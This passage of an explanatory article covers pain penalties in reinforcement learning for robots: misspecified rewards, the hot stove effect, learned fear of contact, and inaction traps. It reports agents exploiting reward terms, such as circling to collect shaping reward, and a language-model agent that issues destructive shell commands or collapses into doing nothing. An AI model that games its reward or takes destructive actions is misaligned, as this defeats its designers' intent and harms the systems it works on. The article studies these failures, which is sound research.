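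One way to find that value is to express everything in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, values a statistical life, a measure for pricing small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million as of 2020. Suppose that replacing a robot's finger costs $400, one hard blow in a hundred breaks it, and a finished job is worth 50 cents. A hard blow then costs $4 on average, so its penalty should equal the reward for eight jobs. This calculation requires an estimate of how often a blow causes damage, which Huang and colleagues did not have.

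The designer must also avoid penalizing the same harm twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both of which include the damage to the car. A walking robot with separate penalties for noise and impact has the same problem, since a heavy footstep triggers both. The total penalty for the footstep is then larger than either weight suggests.

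### Weights found by trial and error

Few designers calculate penalties this way. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by hand until the learned driving looked satisfactory. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Half had most recently worked on a robotics task, and 22 of the 24 had refined their latest reward function by trial and error.

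To see how well this works, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a task on a small grid of squares. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. A simulated agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible fed. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed with thirsty or not. Participants had an hour to choose the numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results.

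Of the 30 final reward functions, 25 made the intended behaviour the best policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53 percent) had misspecified the reward for a problem with four numbers.

People went wrong mainly by rating how good each situation was and forgetting that the ratings would add up. Booth and colleagues heard 83 percent of participants reason this way, while only 30 percent mentioned accumulation. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking can collect 0.3 over and over. If it walks to the food, it risks losing 1 on every step that it is both hungry and thirsty, so the best policy under these rewards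 is to keep drinking forever and never eat.

Designers can easily make the same mistake with pain penalties. They may set the penalty by judging how bad a single bump is, but training adds up the penalties for every bump on the way to the goal. Another participant working on the grid task noticed that the large penalty for being hungry and thirsty also applied during the agent's unavoidable walk back to the water.

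Booth and colleagues also tested whether reward values that work well still do so when the rest of the training set-up changes. They trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions, using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each situation. One function gave a penalty of −1 in every situation except being fed and not thirsty, which earned 0.1. With a discount of 0.8, agents were fed for about 87,000 to 102,000 of the 400,000 training steps, but with a discount of 0.99, they were fed for only 5,000 to 20,000.

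Booth and colleagues picked out this case because the difference was so large, but the general pattern was not much better. They ranked all the reward functions under one setting and again under another, then compared the two lists with a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across changes in the discount and the learning rate, the result was between 0.04 and 0.12. A weight such as the 0.2 that Ségas and colleagues chose for their heat penalty may therefore not suit a different algorithm or discount.

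Booth and colleagues report that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their reward function, meaning they had tuned it to one particular algorithm. The test was lenient. It counted anyone who had earlier tried a reward function that beat their final one by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps in each 200-step episode, under any of three standard algorithms. The finding that 16 of 30 got the task itself wrong is more reliable, though it comes from a single grid world and a one-hour session. Robot designers have more time but also more numbers to set. The reward Rudin and colleagues used for their walking robots had nine weighted terms.

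### Terms that leave the best policy unchanged

There is a kind of extra reward term whose size can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every situation. When the robot moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward

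F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is −5 when a finger is close to a block and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.99. Moving close to the block brings a reward of −4.95. Moving away on the next step brings 5, which is worth 4.95 after one step of discounting, so the two rewards cancel. If the finger stays near the block for longer, the robot receives 0.05 at each extra step, which exactly offsets the additional discounting of the 5 it receives when the finger moves away.

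Over a whole run along any path, the potentials cancel in the same way, leaving only that of the starting situation, which is the same for all policies. In a task that can end, the potential has to be 0 at the end, or the early-ending problem returns. The extra term can speed up or slow down learning, but it doesn't change the ranking of policies from any given start.

According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), any shaping term that is not based on a potential changes the best policy in at least one task. For example, an agent that earns a reward for moving towards a goal but loses nothing for moving away can drive in circles and collect the reward on every lap. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this kind to terms without a potential.

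A pain penalty is not normally cancelled later in this way. Huang and colleagues penalize increases in fingertip force and ignore decreases. If their penalty were proportional to each increase and they gave equal credit for decreases, their term would have the potential form, apart from discounting. A finger could then hit the block with any amount of force, and the credit for letting go would cancel the penalty.

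Refunding the penalty would also defeat its purpose. The task reward alone gave the hand no incentive to press gently, and a term that left the best policy unchanged would not add one. The designer adds a pain penalty because they want a different policy from the one that is best under the task reward, so they can't also have a guarantee that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged.

Whether the change does any good depends on what the penalty measures. Knox and colleagues distinguish between outcomes that people care about and hints about how to achieve them. Damage is an outcome people care about, so if its penalty is weighted correctly, giving up some task reward to reduce damage is a gain. Penalties on foot speed or lane changes are closer to hints. Knox and colleagues found such hints in 13 of the 19 driving publications, including a penalty for changing lanes that would discourage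 a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

A designer can set the reward's penalty for damage to match the actual harm and put hints about avoiding it into a separate potential. The Brown slides give the example of a cart balancing a pole. The true penalty applies only when the pole crashes, while a potential based on the pole's angle gives the learner an early signal that tipping is bad. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for several learning methods, adding such a term has the same effect as starting the learner with different predictions. In a robot, that would amount to an initial fear that experience can correct. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful robot learning has relied on simpler, direct terms that carry no such guarantee.

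## How can a penalty teach a robot to fear something harmless?

A penalty meant to prevent harm can leave a robot permanently avoiding something harmless. The critic learns to predict the penalty from whatever came before it, and the prediction spreads to similar situations. The robot then avoids all of them, so it never collects the data that would show the prediction to be wrong.

### From one penalty to many predictions

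After a penalty, the update rule lowers the critic's prediction for the preceding situation. That situation includes everything the sensors reported, such as the position of the finger, the colour of the block and the hum of a fan, whether or not it helped cause the penalty. If the fan was running during the first few hard blows, the critic may come to predict a penalty whenever the microphone picks up the hum.

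Some researchers have produced this kind of link on purpose. In *A neurocomputational amygdala model of auditory fear conditioning*, which preceded their study of NAO's arm, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter built a neural network that imitates the brain circuits thought to underlie fear. During training, the network receives a tone together with an unpleasant signal and learns to associate the two. The tone is harmless and doesn't cause the unpleasant signal. The researchers tested the model only in simulation, though they designed it to run on NAO later.

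A simple critic shows how such a prediction spreads. Suppose the critic describes objects by two features, being within reach and being hard. It keeps one number for each feature, starting at 0, and predicts the return from touching an object by adding the numbers for the features the object has. The robot then touches a hard block within reach several times and receives a penalty of 5 each time. Because the two features always occurred together, the update rule splits the loss equally between them, and both numbers settle at −2.5. The critic now predicts −2.5 for a soft sponge within reach, although the robot has never touched a sponge.

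Touching the sponge a few times would correct this. The touches would bring no penalty, so the number for being within reach would rise towards 0, and further blows from the block would push the number for hardness towards −5. But a robot that acts on the prediction of −2.5 avoids the sponge, so it doesn't get this correction. A neural network has thousands of such numbers and learns its own features, so an engineer can't easily tell in advance which other objects the robot will start to avoid.

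People make a similar mistake. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* describes simulations and an experiment that link lasting avoidance to attending to only some features when sorting things into categories. Someone who attends only to colour and falls ill after eating a red berry would then avoid every red berry, including the edible ones.

Watson and Rayner taught an infant, Albert, to cry at a white rat by striking a steel bar, and claimed that his avoidance then spread to other things. They reported that he also reacted badly to a rabbit, a dog and a fur coat, but still played happily with his wooden blocks. Besides the experiment's general weaknesses, this claim has the problem that Watson and Rayner had also struck the bar with the rabbit and the dog present before the last round of tests. Albert's later reactions to those animals may therefore not have spread from the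 rat. The experiment also could not test whether avoidance makes a fear last, because the experimenters decided when the rat appeared, whereas a robot often decides for itself whether to approach an object again.

### The hot stove effect

Some simple numbers show how avoidance makes an error permanent. Suppose an action pays 1 nine times in ten and −5 the other time. Its average value is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

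so a robot with no better option should keep doing it. Now take a learner that starts with an estimate of 0, moves its estimate halfway towards each outcome, and acts only while the estimate is not negative. Successes raise the estimate to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, but never above 1. A penalty then moves it halfway to −5, which always leaves it below −2. The learner therefore quits after its first penalty, no matter how many successes came before.

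The chance of avoiding a penalty for 20 attempts is 0.9²⁰, so only 12 percent of such learners are still trying after that. On average they make ten attempts and earn 4 in total. Over a thousand attempts, they would have earned about 400. Once a learner has quit, its estimate stays somewhere between −2.5 and −2 because it never tries the action again.

An error in the other direction wouldn't last, because a learner that overrates an action keeps choosing it, and the disappointing outcomes lower its estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the idea to Mark Twain's remark that after jumping on a hot stove, a cat never jumps on any stove again, even a cold one.

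Denrell and March used the effect to explain why people and organisations often seem averse to risk and change. Repeating what has worked is enough to produce this pattern, even in someone who doesn't dislike risk. They found that this way of learning creates a bias against risky or new alternatives, and touching things is both risky and new for a robot early in training.

Denrell and March also found that slower learning weakens the effect. If the learner in the example moved its estimate only a tenth of the way towards each outcome, it would keep choosing the action after its first penalty if at least eight successes had come first, which happens 43 percent of the time. But they point out that slow learners also take longer to abandon actions that really are bad. Suppose an action has reliably earned a reward of 1, and then a fault makes it bring a penalty of 1 every time. The fast learner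 stops after two bad outcomes and the slow one after seven. If each bad outcome is a blow to a robot's finger, the five extra blows may do too much damage.

Most robots in training never give up an action completely, because their learning methods make some of their choices random. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that a learner that merely samples an alternative less often after a bad start will, on average, underestimate it. In one example, the payoffs average 0 and typically vary by about 1 in either direction. The learner tries the alternative twice, then ten more times if the first two payoffs averaged above 0, but only once more if they averaged below it.

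On average, a first average of 1 shrinks to 1/6 after the ten further tries, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 because it gets just one more try. Over many learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7 percent of the estimates are below the true value.

The bias also grows in proportion to how much the payoffs vary. With payoffs five times as variable, the average estimate in the same example is −0.705. Pain penalties can make payoffs vary a lot because they are often rare and much larger than the task reward. The bias fades with enough further samples, so a robot that can practise millions of times in simulation has an advantage over one that learns on real hardware. But processing the evidence better doesn't fully solve the problem. Denrell showed that even among learners who apply probability theory perfectly, most can end up with estimates that are too low, although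 their average estimate is correct.

### A robot hand that learned to avoid contact

The clearest robot example is the Shadow Dexterous Hand that Huang and colleagues trained to press a block. Under their impact penalty, a single fingertip that presses with 5 newtons all at once gets a total reward of about −4, one that reaches that force in ten equal steps gets about +0.76, and a hand that touches nothing gets 0.

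Careful contact therefore had a higher return than no contact, but when trained with only the task reward and the impact penalty, the simulated hand reliably learned to touch nothing. Huang and colleagues write that "the agent learns to be afraid of contact". The gentle press the designers wanted had the highest return, so the penalty was not misspecified, but the agent stopped exploring before it found that behaviour.

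A beginner incurs penalties well before it earns the reward, because a gentle press that stops at 3 newtons, short of the required 5, earns nothing. If a beginner's contacts bring an average penalty of 1 each, and only one in ten ends in a successful press with a reward of 1, then each contact brings an average of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The critic would correctly predict a loss for a hand at that skill level, but it has no data showing that a more skilled hand would gain from touching the block.

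Huang and colleagues tried to get the hand to return to the block by adding a curiosity reward, which is extra reward for outcomes that the system fails to predict. In their first version, five neural networks learned to predict the hand's next joint positions, joint speeds and touch readings. The reward was larger when the networks had given the actual result a low probability.

Huang and colleagues first tested this without any task reward. With curiosity alone, the hardest impact in each trial was typically between 5 and 15 newtons. Adding the impact penalty brought it below 5 newtons, but the hand then spent its time in unusual postures and touched little. The hand has 24 degrees of freedom, so it can produce plenty of surprises without touching anything. When they added the task reward, the combination of curiosity and impact penalty failed to learn the press, just as the penalty alone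 had.

What worked was curiosity about the penalty itself. Five networks now predicted only the impact penalty, and the hand earned a bonus when they were wrong. To keep the hand from seeking out violent blows, Huang and colleagues made the bonus depend on how large the penalty was:

penalty and bonus together = b × surprise − (1 − b) × penalty

The value of b is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. Suppose the midpoint of b is set at a penalty of 2, one of the values Huang and colleagues tried. For a jump of 1 newton, b is about 0.98, so the hand loses almost none of its reward and gains a bonus if the touch was surprising. For a jump of 5 newtons, b is about 0.002, and nearly the whole penalty remains. The bonus applies only when there is some penalty, so waving in empty air earns no bonus. Huang and colleagues compare this to children's risky play, which researchers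 think helps children learn their physical limits.

With this addition, the simulated hand learned to press the block gently, and it learned as quickly as a hand with no impact penalty. The designer still has to choose the midpoint of b manually. A higher value makes the task easier to learn but allows harder impacts on average.

In a second task, Huang and colleagues made the simulated block fragile, so that any impact above 3 newtons broke it, ended the attempt and subtracted 0.5 from the reward. Success now added 5. The hand trained on this task reward alone, with no impact penalty, broke the block a few times and then learned to avoid it, even though the rewards strongly favoured trying. A hand that succeeded once in ten attempts and broke the block in the other nine would still have gained 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 in total.

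Adding the impact penalty helped on this task. From a broken block, the hand can learn only that the blow was too hard, but from the graded penalty it can also learn that a jump of 1 newton is better than a jump of 2.5. The penalty for breaking the block caused the fear, and the finer impact penalty taught the hand which contacts were safe. Curiosity about the penalty again worked better than general curiosity, and it was the only method with which the hand learned both tasks well.

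Huang and colleagues repeated the tasks on a real Shadow Hand with a foam block. They trained each policy for only 25,000 steps, compared with 500,000 in simulation, and made each learning update ten times larger to compensate. The policy with penalty-focused curiosity learned the ordinary press and was the most consistent with the fragile block. The policies with the penalty alone and with general curiosity didn't learn to press. The evidence is fairly narrow because each method had only three training runs on the real hand, all with a single block.

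### What later tactile studies found

A robot can also fail to touch things without having learned to fear them. In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) let a simulated gripper explore with no task reward and no penalty, only a bonus for situations where its predictions were uncertain. The gripper rarely engaged with the object unless the bonus included uncertainty about touch. Most possible movements end in empty space, so a robot that explores broadly spends most of its time there. If a robot trained with a penalty avoids contact, training it once without the penalty would help show whether the penalty is the cause.

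When Iten and colleagues directed the curiosity bonus at touch, the gripper grasped the object much more often, and the recorded movements were useful for training it to pick up and place things. With four objects, though, the gripper stayed mostly on one of them when the bonus was for touch alone. Adding a curiosity bonus for vision raised the effective number of objects it grasped to about two. This suggests that a robot could lose its general reluctance to touch things and still know very little about most of the objects around it.

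In *ContactExplorer*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) argue against basing curiosity on predicted forces, which are hard to predict because a robot hand's fingers make and break contact abruptly. They also consider the gentleness signal of Huang and colleagues too coarse, because it covers the whole hand and doesn't show which finger touched which part of an object. Their method instead counts how often each finger has touched each region. If a finger has touched a region n times, the next touch has a weight of 1/√(n + 1), which is 1 for the first contact, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth.

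In simulation, this method learned faster and succeeded more often than four alternatives across seven tasks. It was the only one to make progress at retrieving an object from a walled space. But Liu and colleagues don't penalise hard impacts, so their experiments don't show whether counting contacts would overcome a robot's fear of hard impacts.

*Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) combined the two signals more directly, in a task where a simulated arm had to push a block to a target. A reward for touching the block drew the arm towards it, which helped most at the start of training. A penalty for forces above 50 newtons discouraged dangerous pushing. The arm with both signals did best throughout.

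Other designers reduce the risk of early fear by changing what the robot experiences first. *DexSkin* (2025) starts with a policy that has learned a task from 50 human demonstrations, then penalises pressure above a threshold. The robot can therefore grasp a berry before it is first penalised for squeezing one too hard. *DexDrummer* (2026), which trains robot hands to play the drums, disables contact between the stick and the drum for the first part of training.

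Not every contact penalty produces avoidance, either. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025), a penalty for unwanted fingertip collisions made a simulated hand learn faster at first. Training without it eventually reached the same score and the same way of playing, but the hand spent much of its early training forcing its fingertips inside the simulated piano. The penalty may have been safe because it didn't apply to ordinary keystrokes, so the hand always had a rewarding kind of contact available.

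### Fear built in on purpose

The learner that quits after its first penalty gives up an average of 0.4 per attempt, which is a mistake only if −5 correctly reflects the harm. Some designers want a robot to avoid such situations even when the average outcome is good. Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs, in *An autonomous social robot in fear*, gave their robot Maggie a mechanism for this. If people or objects in some situation usually benefit the robot but occasionally damage it, the average outcome is still good, and an ordinary learner keeps going back. Their mechanism learns to recognise these situations as dangerous. They compare it to a fear of flying, in which a person is terrified of a very unlikely crash. The mechanism carries a similar risk, because the robot could learn to fear something that is very unlikely to harm it.

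Another reason to build in fear is that learned fear can disappear. A neural network learns mainly from recent experience. Once a robot is good at avoiding a disaster, its recent experience contains none, and the network can gradually lose the predictions of low reward that kept the robot safe. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that this leads to repeated accidents. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the network forgets large penalties too.

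Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a disaster will follow within a set number of steps. They call that number the fear radius. After each disaster, the program stores the states that led up to it in a permanent danger set, while other states go into a safe set. Training draws half of its examples from each set, so the danger examples never drop out. The learner then aims for

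reward + predicted future return − λ × fear

where fear is the model's output, between 0 and 1, and λ is a weight called the fear factor. This makes the learned fear an extra penalty, which arrives before the harm does.

One test was a simple game in which a player on a hill earns more by standing higher but dies if it goes over the edge. A standard learner soon found a good policy, but then began always moving uphill and repeatedly fell off. With a fear radius of 5 steps and a fear factor of 40, the deaths stopped within 14 runs.

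The warning also had to come early enough. When Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 5 steps for balancing a pole on a moving cart, the results were unreliable. In the bad runs, the model predicted danger only in the last five steps, when it was too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 steps worked better.

The results on Atari games varied more. In Asteroids, the learner with fear scored higher and died less often than the standard learner. In Seaquest, it scored higher but died about as often. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the standard learner never scored within the time allowed, while the one with fear learned to cross. A fear of cars can evidently help a learner get across by ruling out many bad ways to cross.

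Lipton and colleagues also calculated how much an accurate fear model can lower the average reward per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, the reduction is at most λ × ε, where λ is the fear factor. With a fear factor of 0.5 and 1 percent of the time in danger states, that is at most 0.005.

This guarantee is much weaker for a robot that has to touch things. The finger is close to the block just before a hard blow, but it passes through the same states just before a gentle press. If a good policy spends half its time in those states, the bound rises to 0.25, a quarter of the largest possible reward. The guarantee also assumes that the fear model is accurate. Lipton and colleagues prove that the loss from the model's errors shrinks as the model is trained on more data, but a robot that avoids a place gathers little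 data there.

The way the model is trained can also cause false alarms. Imagine a delivery robot that passes through the same doorway on every run, and suppose that one run in a hundred ends in a crash just beyond it. With a fear radius of 5, the doorway is one of the five states stored after each crash, so it makes up a fifth of the danger set. If the other runs last 100 steps each, it makes up about a hundredth of the safe set. Because training draws equally from both, the model learns to output

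0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95

for a doorway that precedes a crash only 1 percent of the time. Equal sampling keeps rare disasters from being forgotten, but it also makes the model exaggerate the danger of ordinary places that happen to come before them. An engineer who uses this method should check the model's output against the actual accident rate.

Another approach tries to teach fear without accidents. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) were inspired by parents who warn a child about a hot stove. In their simulated sidewalk, a misstep ends the episode but brings no penalty, so the agent gets no direct signal that anything went wrong. They gave a memory network 38 short image sequences that approached the danger and 38 that didn't. During training, the agent received a penalty whenever its recent views resembled the dangerous sequences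 closely enough.

A threshold sets how close the match has to be. With a low threshold, even a vague resemblance triggers the penalty. Sanchez and colleagues also tested an older method that compares single images instead of sequences. The table gives averages over five training runs, each with 1,000 episodes of up to 150 steps.

| Type of fear | Average episode length (steps) | Average task reward |
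|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 |
| Single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |

The low and middle thresholds kept the agent alive somewhat longer, but it almost never reached the goal. For comparison, a method that started from a ready-made good policy earned an average reward of 0.769. At the highest threshold, the agent survived no longer than it did with no fear. Sanchez and colleagues liken the behaviour at low thresholds to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people treat irrelevant features of a situation as signs of danger. An agent with a low threshold avoided anything that looked like the examples, including places it might have needed to pass through.

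The single-image method hurt the agent's performance most. It produced a small penalty at every step, wherever the agent was, so the best policy was to end the episode as soon as possible. The agent walked into the danger it was supposed to avoid, and its episodes lasted about half as long as those of an agent with no fear. Sanchez and colleagues advise against using fear conditioning in critical infrastructure, because a badly set threshold could lead an agent to take unexpected risks.

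## Why do some robots trained with penalties stop acting altogether?

A robot that learns to avoid harmless things can end up avoiding almost everything. It is then in an inaction trap, where acting has so far brought it more penalty than reward and training has steered it towards doing little or nothing. One possible cause is that doing nothing has the highest return under the reward function. The penalty is then misspecified, and more training won't help because the robot has already found the best policy. The other possible cause is that careful action would have a higher return, but the robot hasn't become skilled enough to discover this.

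An engineer can often identify the cause by comparing the return for holding still with the return of the best careful policy the engineer can find, both calculated under the final reward function. The careful policy can come from a hand-written program, a human demonstration or a training run with smaller penalties. If it scores higher, the learner is stuck on a worse policy. If holding still scores higher, the penalty is probably misspecified, though a better careful policy may still exist.

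By this test, the Shadow Hand that learned to touch nothing was stuck, because pressing gently would have earned more reward. In the earlier example of a robot that fetches a cup, a beginner that stays put is stuck if the penalty for a bump is 5. A penalty of 100 is misspecified, because even a skilled robot would then stay put.

### Quiet walking for a robot dog

Owners of aibo, Sony's robot dog, complain that it walks too loudly. In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) trained it in simulation to put its feet down more slowly. At each time step, the robot can earn up to 1 for moving at the commanded speed and up to 1 for turning at the commanded rate. The main noise penalty is a weight multiplied by the square of the feet's contact speed. Squaring the speed makes physical sense because a foot's kinetic energy grows with the square of its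 speed, and some of that energy turns into sound when the foot lands. Two smaller penalties cover sudden joint movements and sudden body rotations, which often follow a loud step.

The strict version of the reward gives foot speed a weight of −25. When Watanabe and colleagues used it from the start, either training never settled on a policy or the robot learned to stand still. They call standing still "a strong local minimum", meaning that small changes in behaviour don't improve on it, although a large change might. When they used a weight of −5 throughout, the robot learned to walk, but with only about half the noise reduction they eventually achieved.

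They therefore divided training into two stages. The robot first learned to walk with the weight on foot speed at −5. Once its two tracking rewards added up to more than 1.5, apparently out of a maximum of 2, they changed that weight to −25 and doubled the weights on the two smaller noise penalties. The robot learned to walk quietly this way.

To keep the gait quiet, the policy controls the stiffness of each joint as well as its target position. Just before a foot lands, the joints of that leg soften and the foot slows down. The shoulder joint then stiffens again to support the body while the other legs move. Aibo detects the landing with a simple on-off switch in each foot, since force sensors would make a household robot too expensive.

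Without these switches, the curriculum failed. The robot fell frequently at the start of the strict stage and then learned not to walk. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell when to stiffen its legs. Perhaps no gait possible without the switches would earn more reward than standing still, in which case the strict penalty weights are badly set for that version of the robot. Or such a gait may exist, but the learner didn't find it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that a penalty weight that works for one robot can immobilise another with poorer sensors.

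In simulation, the quiet policy's average foot contact speed was 0.123 metres per second, compared with 0.417 for a standard learned policy that had no noise penalties, control over joint stiffness or curriculum. On the real robot, a microphone in the head recorded less noise from the quiet policy than from the standard one. The quiet policy was also quieter than both of Sony's controllers, including one designed for quiet walking.

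The quiet policy was also the worst at climbing. Watanabe and colleagues gave the robot 20 seconds to cross a slope half a metre long and made the slope steeper from trial to trial. The standard policy, which was the loudest, managed the steepest slope, at 7 degrees. When the researchers raised the maximum height of the bumps in the simulated ground from 1 centimetre to 3, the robot climbed about as well as with the standard policy, and its noise was still the third-lowest of all the versions they compared.

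### What aibo gains by walking

Watanabe and colleagues report average foot speeds but not returns, so applying the test takes some rough arithmetic. If the reported averages are ordinary speeds, which the penalty formula then squares, the costs per time step under the strict weight are:

loud gait = 25 × 0.417² ≈ 4.3

quiet gait = 25 × 0.123² ≈ 0.4

The other two noise penalties add about 0.3 for the loud gait and 0.06 for the quiet one. These figures are probably a little low, because squaring an average gives a smaller number than averaging the squares.

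Perfect tracking earns 2 per step, so the loud gait loses reward overall and the quiet gait gains it. A robot just learning to walk will probably step at least as clumsily as the loud gait, so under the strict weight it loses reward whenever it tries to walk. On these numbers, the robot that stood still was stuck.

A robot that stands still also earns some tracking reward, however, which narrows the margin. The reward for speed is exp(−error²/0.06), where the error is the difference between the actual and commanded speeds. If the command is to walk straight ahead at 0.3 metres per second, a robot that stands still earns 1 for not turning and 0.22 for its speed, so perfect walking earns only 0.78 more. After its penalty, the quiet gait still earns about 0.4 more than standing still. At a commanded speed of 0.15 metres per second, walking adds only 0.31, which is less than the quiet gait's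 penalty, though the robot's feet probably land more softly at that speed.

It is also unclear whether the reported averages are already squared. Watanabe and colleagues give them in metres per second but say that they calculated them with the penalty formulas, which include squaring. If the averages are squared, the penalty per step is 10.4 for the loud gait and 3.1 for the quiet one. Standing still would then score higher than even the quiet gait, and the penalty would be misspecified.

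The robot kept walking and following commands under the strict weights, which makes this second reading less likely. But this is weak evidence, because a learner can get stuck in walking as well as in standing still. Comparing the total rewards of the quiet policy and a motionless robot over a few seconds in the simulator would settle the question.

### An arm that would not press a button

A better-documented case of a stuck learner comes from Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm has to press a button in a box without hitting the rest of the box. At each step, it receives

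reward = 0.001 × closeness + 2.5 × depth of press − 0.2 × tanh(F / 20)

F is the largest force, in newtons, between the arm and any part of the box other than the button. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the penalty stays below 0.2 per step. A contact of 5 newtons brings a penalty of about 0.05, and one of 20 newtons brings about 0.15. If the depth is in metres, holding the button down by 2 centimetres brings a reward of 0.05 per step, so even a 5-newton contact with the box cancels it.

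Braun and colleagues then substantially raised the collision penalty to imitate a designer's mistake. They tested the higher penalty on Domino, an existing method that trains several policies at once to solve a task in different ways. All of Domino's policies stopped interacting with the button, and their returns fell to nearly zero.

Their own method first searches for complete movements that work. It describes each movement as a smooth curve with only a few adjustable points, tries many curves and keeps varying the ones that score well. It then trains the policies on a mixture of these movements and the arm's new attempts. Under the same raised penalty, the returns were lower than before, but every policy pressed the button. Pressing it still earned a much higher return than doing nothing, so the policies trained with Domino were stuck.

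The same problem appeared at the original penalty when Braun and colleagues tried a method that explores by adding random noise to the policy's internal parameters. The noise made the arm collide with the box often, and the final policies tended to leave the button alone. Whether a penalty immobilises a learner therefore depends on how the learner explores as well as on the penalty's size.

### A robot that preferred to wait

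The other cause seems more likely for Pepper, a humanoid robot designed to interact with people. In *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018), Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues trained it to greet people in public places such as cafeterias. It could wait, look towards someone, wave or offer a handshake. After each action, a neural network predicted whether a handshake, eye contact and a smile would follow. The robot received a reward of 1 if all three predictions were right, nothing if only some were, and a penalty if all three were wrong. It was therefore penalised for failing to predict people's reactions, even if the greeting went well.

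Qureshi and colleagues compared penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Three volunteers judged whether the robot's choices matched what a person would do, and the robot trained with a penalty of 0.1 did best. With high penalties, the robot mostly waited, occasionally looked at someone, and was less likely to wave or offer its hand. Those two gestures can change what people do next, which makes their reactions harder to predict.

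Lack of experience is an unlikely explanation here. Qureshi and colleagues trained their models on 13,938 interactions that Pepper had recorded over 14 days in an earlier study. The recordings included waves and handshakes regardless of the penalty, so a cautious policy couldn't reduce the data it learned from. Waiting also earns reward, because correctly predicting that nothing will happen counts as much as correctly predicting a handshake.

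Some invented numbers show how a larger penalty can tip the balance. Suppose all three predictions are right 90 percent of the time after a handshake offer and all wrong 5 percent of the time. After waiting, they are all right 87 percent of the time and all wrong 1 percent. For a penalty c, and ignoring later rewards, the average rewards are:

offering a handshake = 0.90 − 0.05c

waiting = 0.87 − 0.01c

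With a penalty of 0.1, attempting the handshake is better, scoring 0.895 against 0.869 for waiting. With a penalty above 0.75, waiting is better. If Pepper's real numbers were similar, waiting was the better choice under the reward it had, and the designer would have to change the reward.

### When every attempt fails

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) also uses the phrase "inaction trap", but it studies language-model agents rather than robots. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove mathematical theorems in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. They compared five kinds of reward, with three training runs for each.

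One kind of reward consisted only of a penalty for steps that Lean rejected. A model that attempts nothing gets no penalty, so doing nothing is the best policy. All three runs with this reward collapsed to almost no successful proofs. Li and Shi also tried combining the penalty with credit for good steps. Two of those runs collapsed, while the third reached perfect success. The successful model presumably earned far more credit than penalty, which would mean that the other two were stuck doing little even though acting could have earned them more. All the runs without a penalty kept producing proofs.

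The evidence is limited because each reward was tested in only three runs and the results varied widely. Li and Shi trust the overall pattern more than the exact numbers. They directed a coding agent that ran the experiments and wrote the paper, and Li works for Pine AI, which sells such agents.

Their explanation of the collapse also applies to robots. In their training method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all get the same task reward, so their scores differ only by the penalty. Suppose four failed attempts contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors, each with a penalty of 1. The average penalty is 1.5, so training favours the attempts with 0 and 1 errors. The attempt with no errors may well be the one in which the model tried nothing.

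A robot that has just started training is often in the same position. If it never reaches the target, its task reward is zero on every attempt, and it gets the highest returns on the attempts where it moves least. Each update then makes it move a little less, which makes it even less likely to reach the target by chance.

A penalty doesn't always make an agent passive. In another experiment, Li and Shi gave a smaller model tasks to complete by typing computer commands. A version rewarded for completing the task and penalized for destructive commands took an average of 0.66 harmful actions per task, compared with 3.71 for a version that received only the reward. The penalized version also took about three times as many productive actions. Both versions completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so it's unclear whether the result would hold for a more capable model.

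### How a curriculum helps

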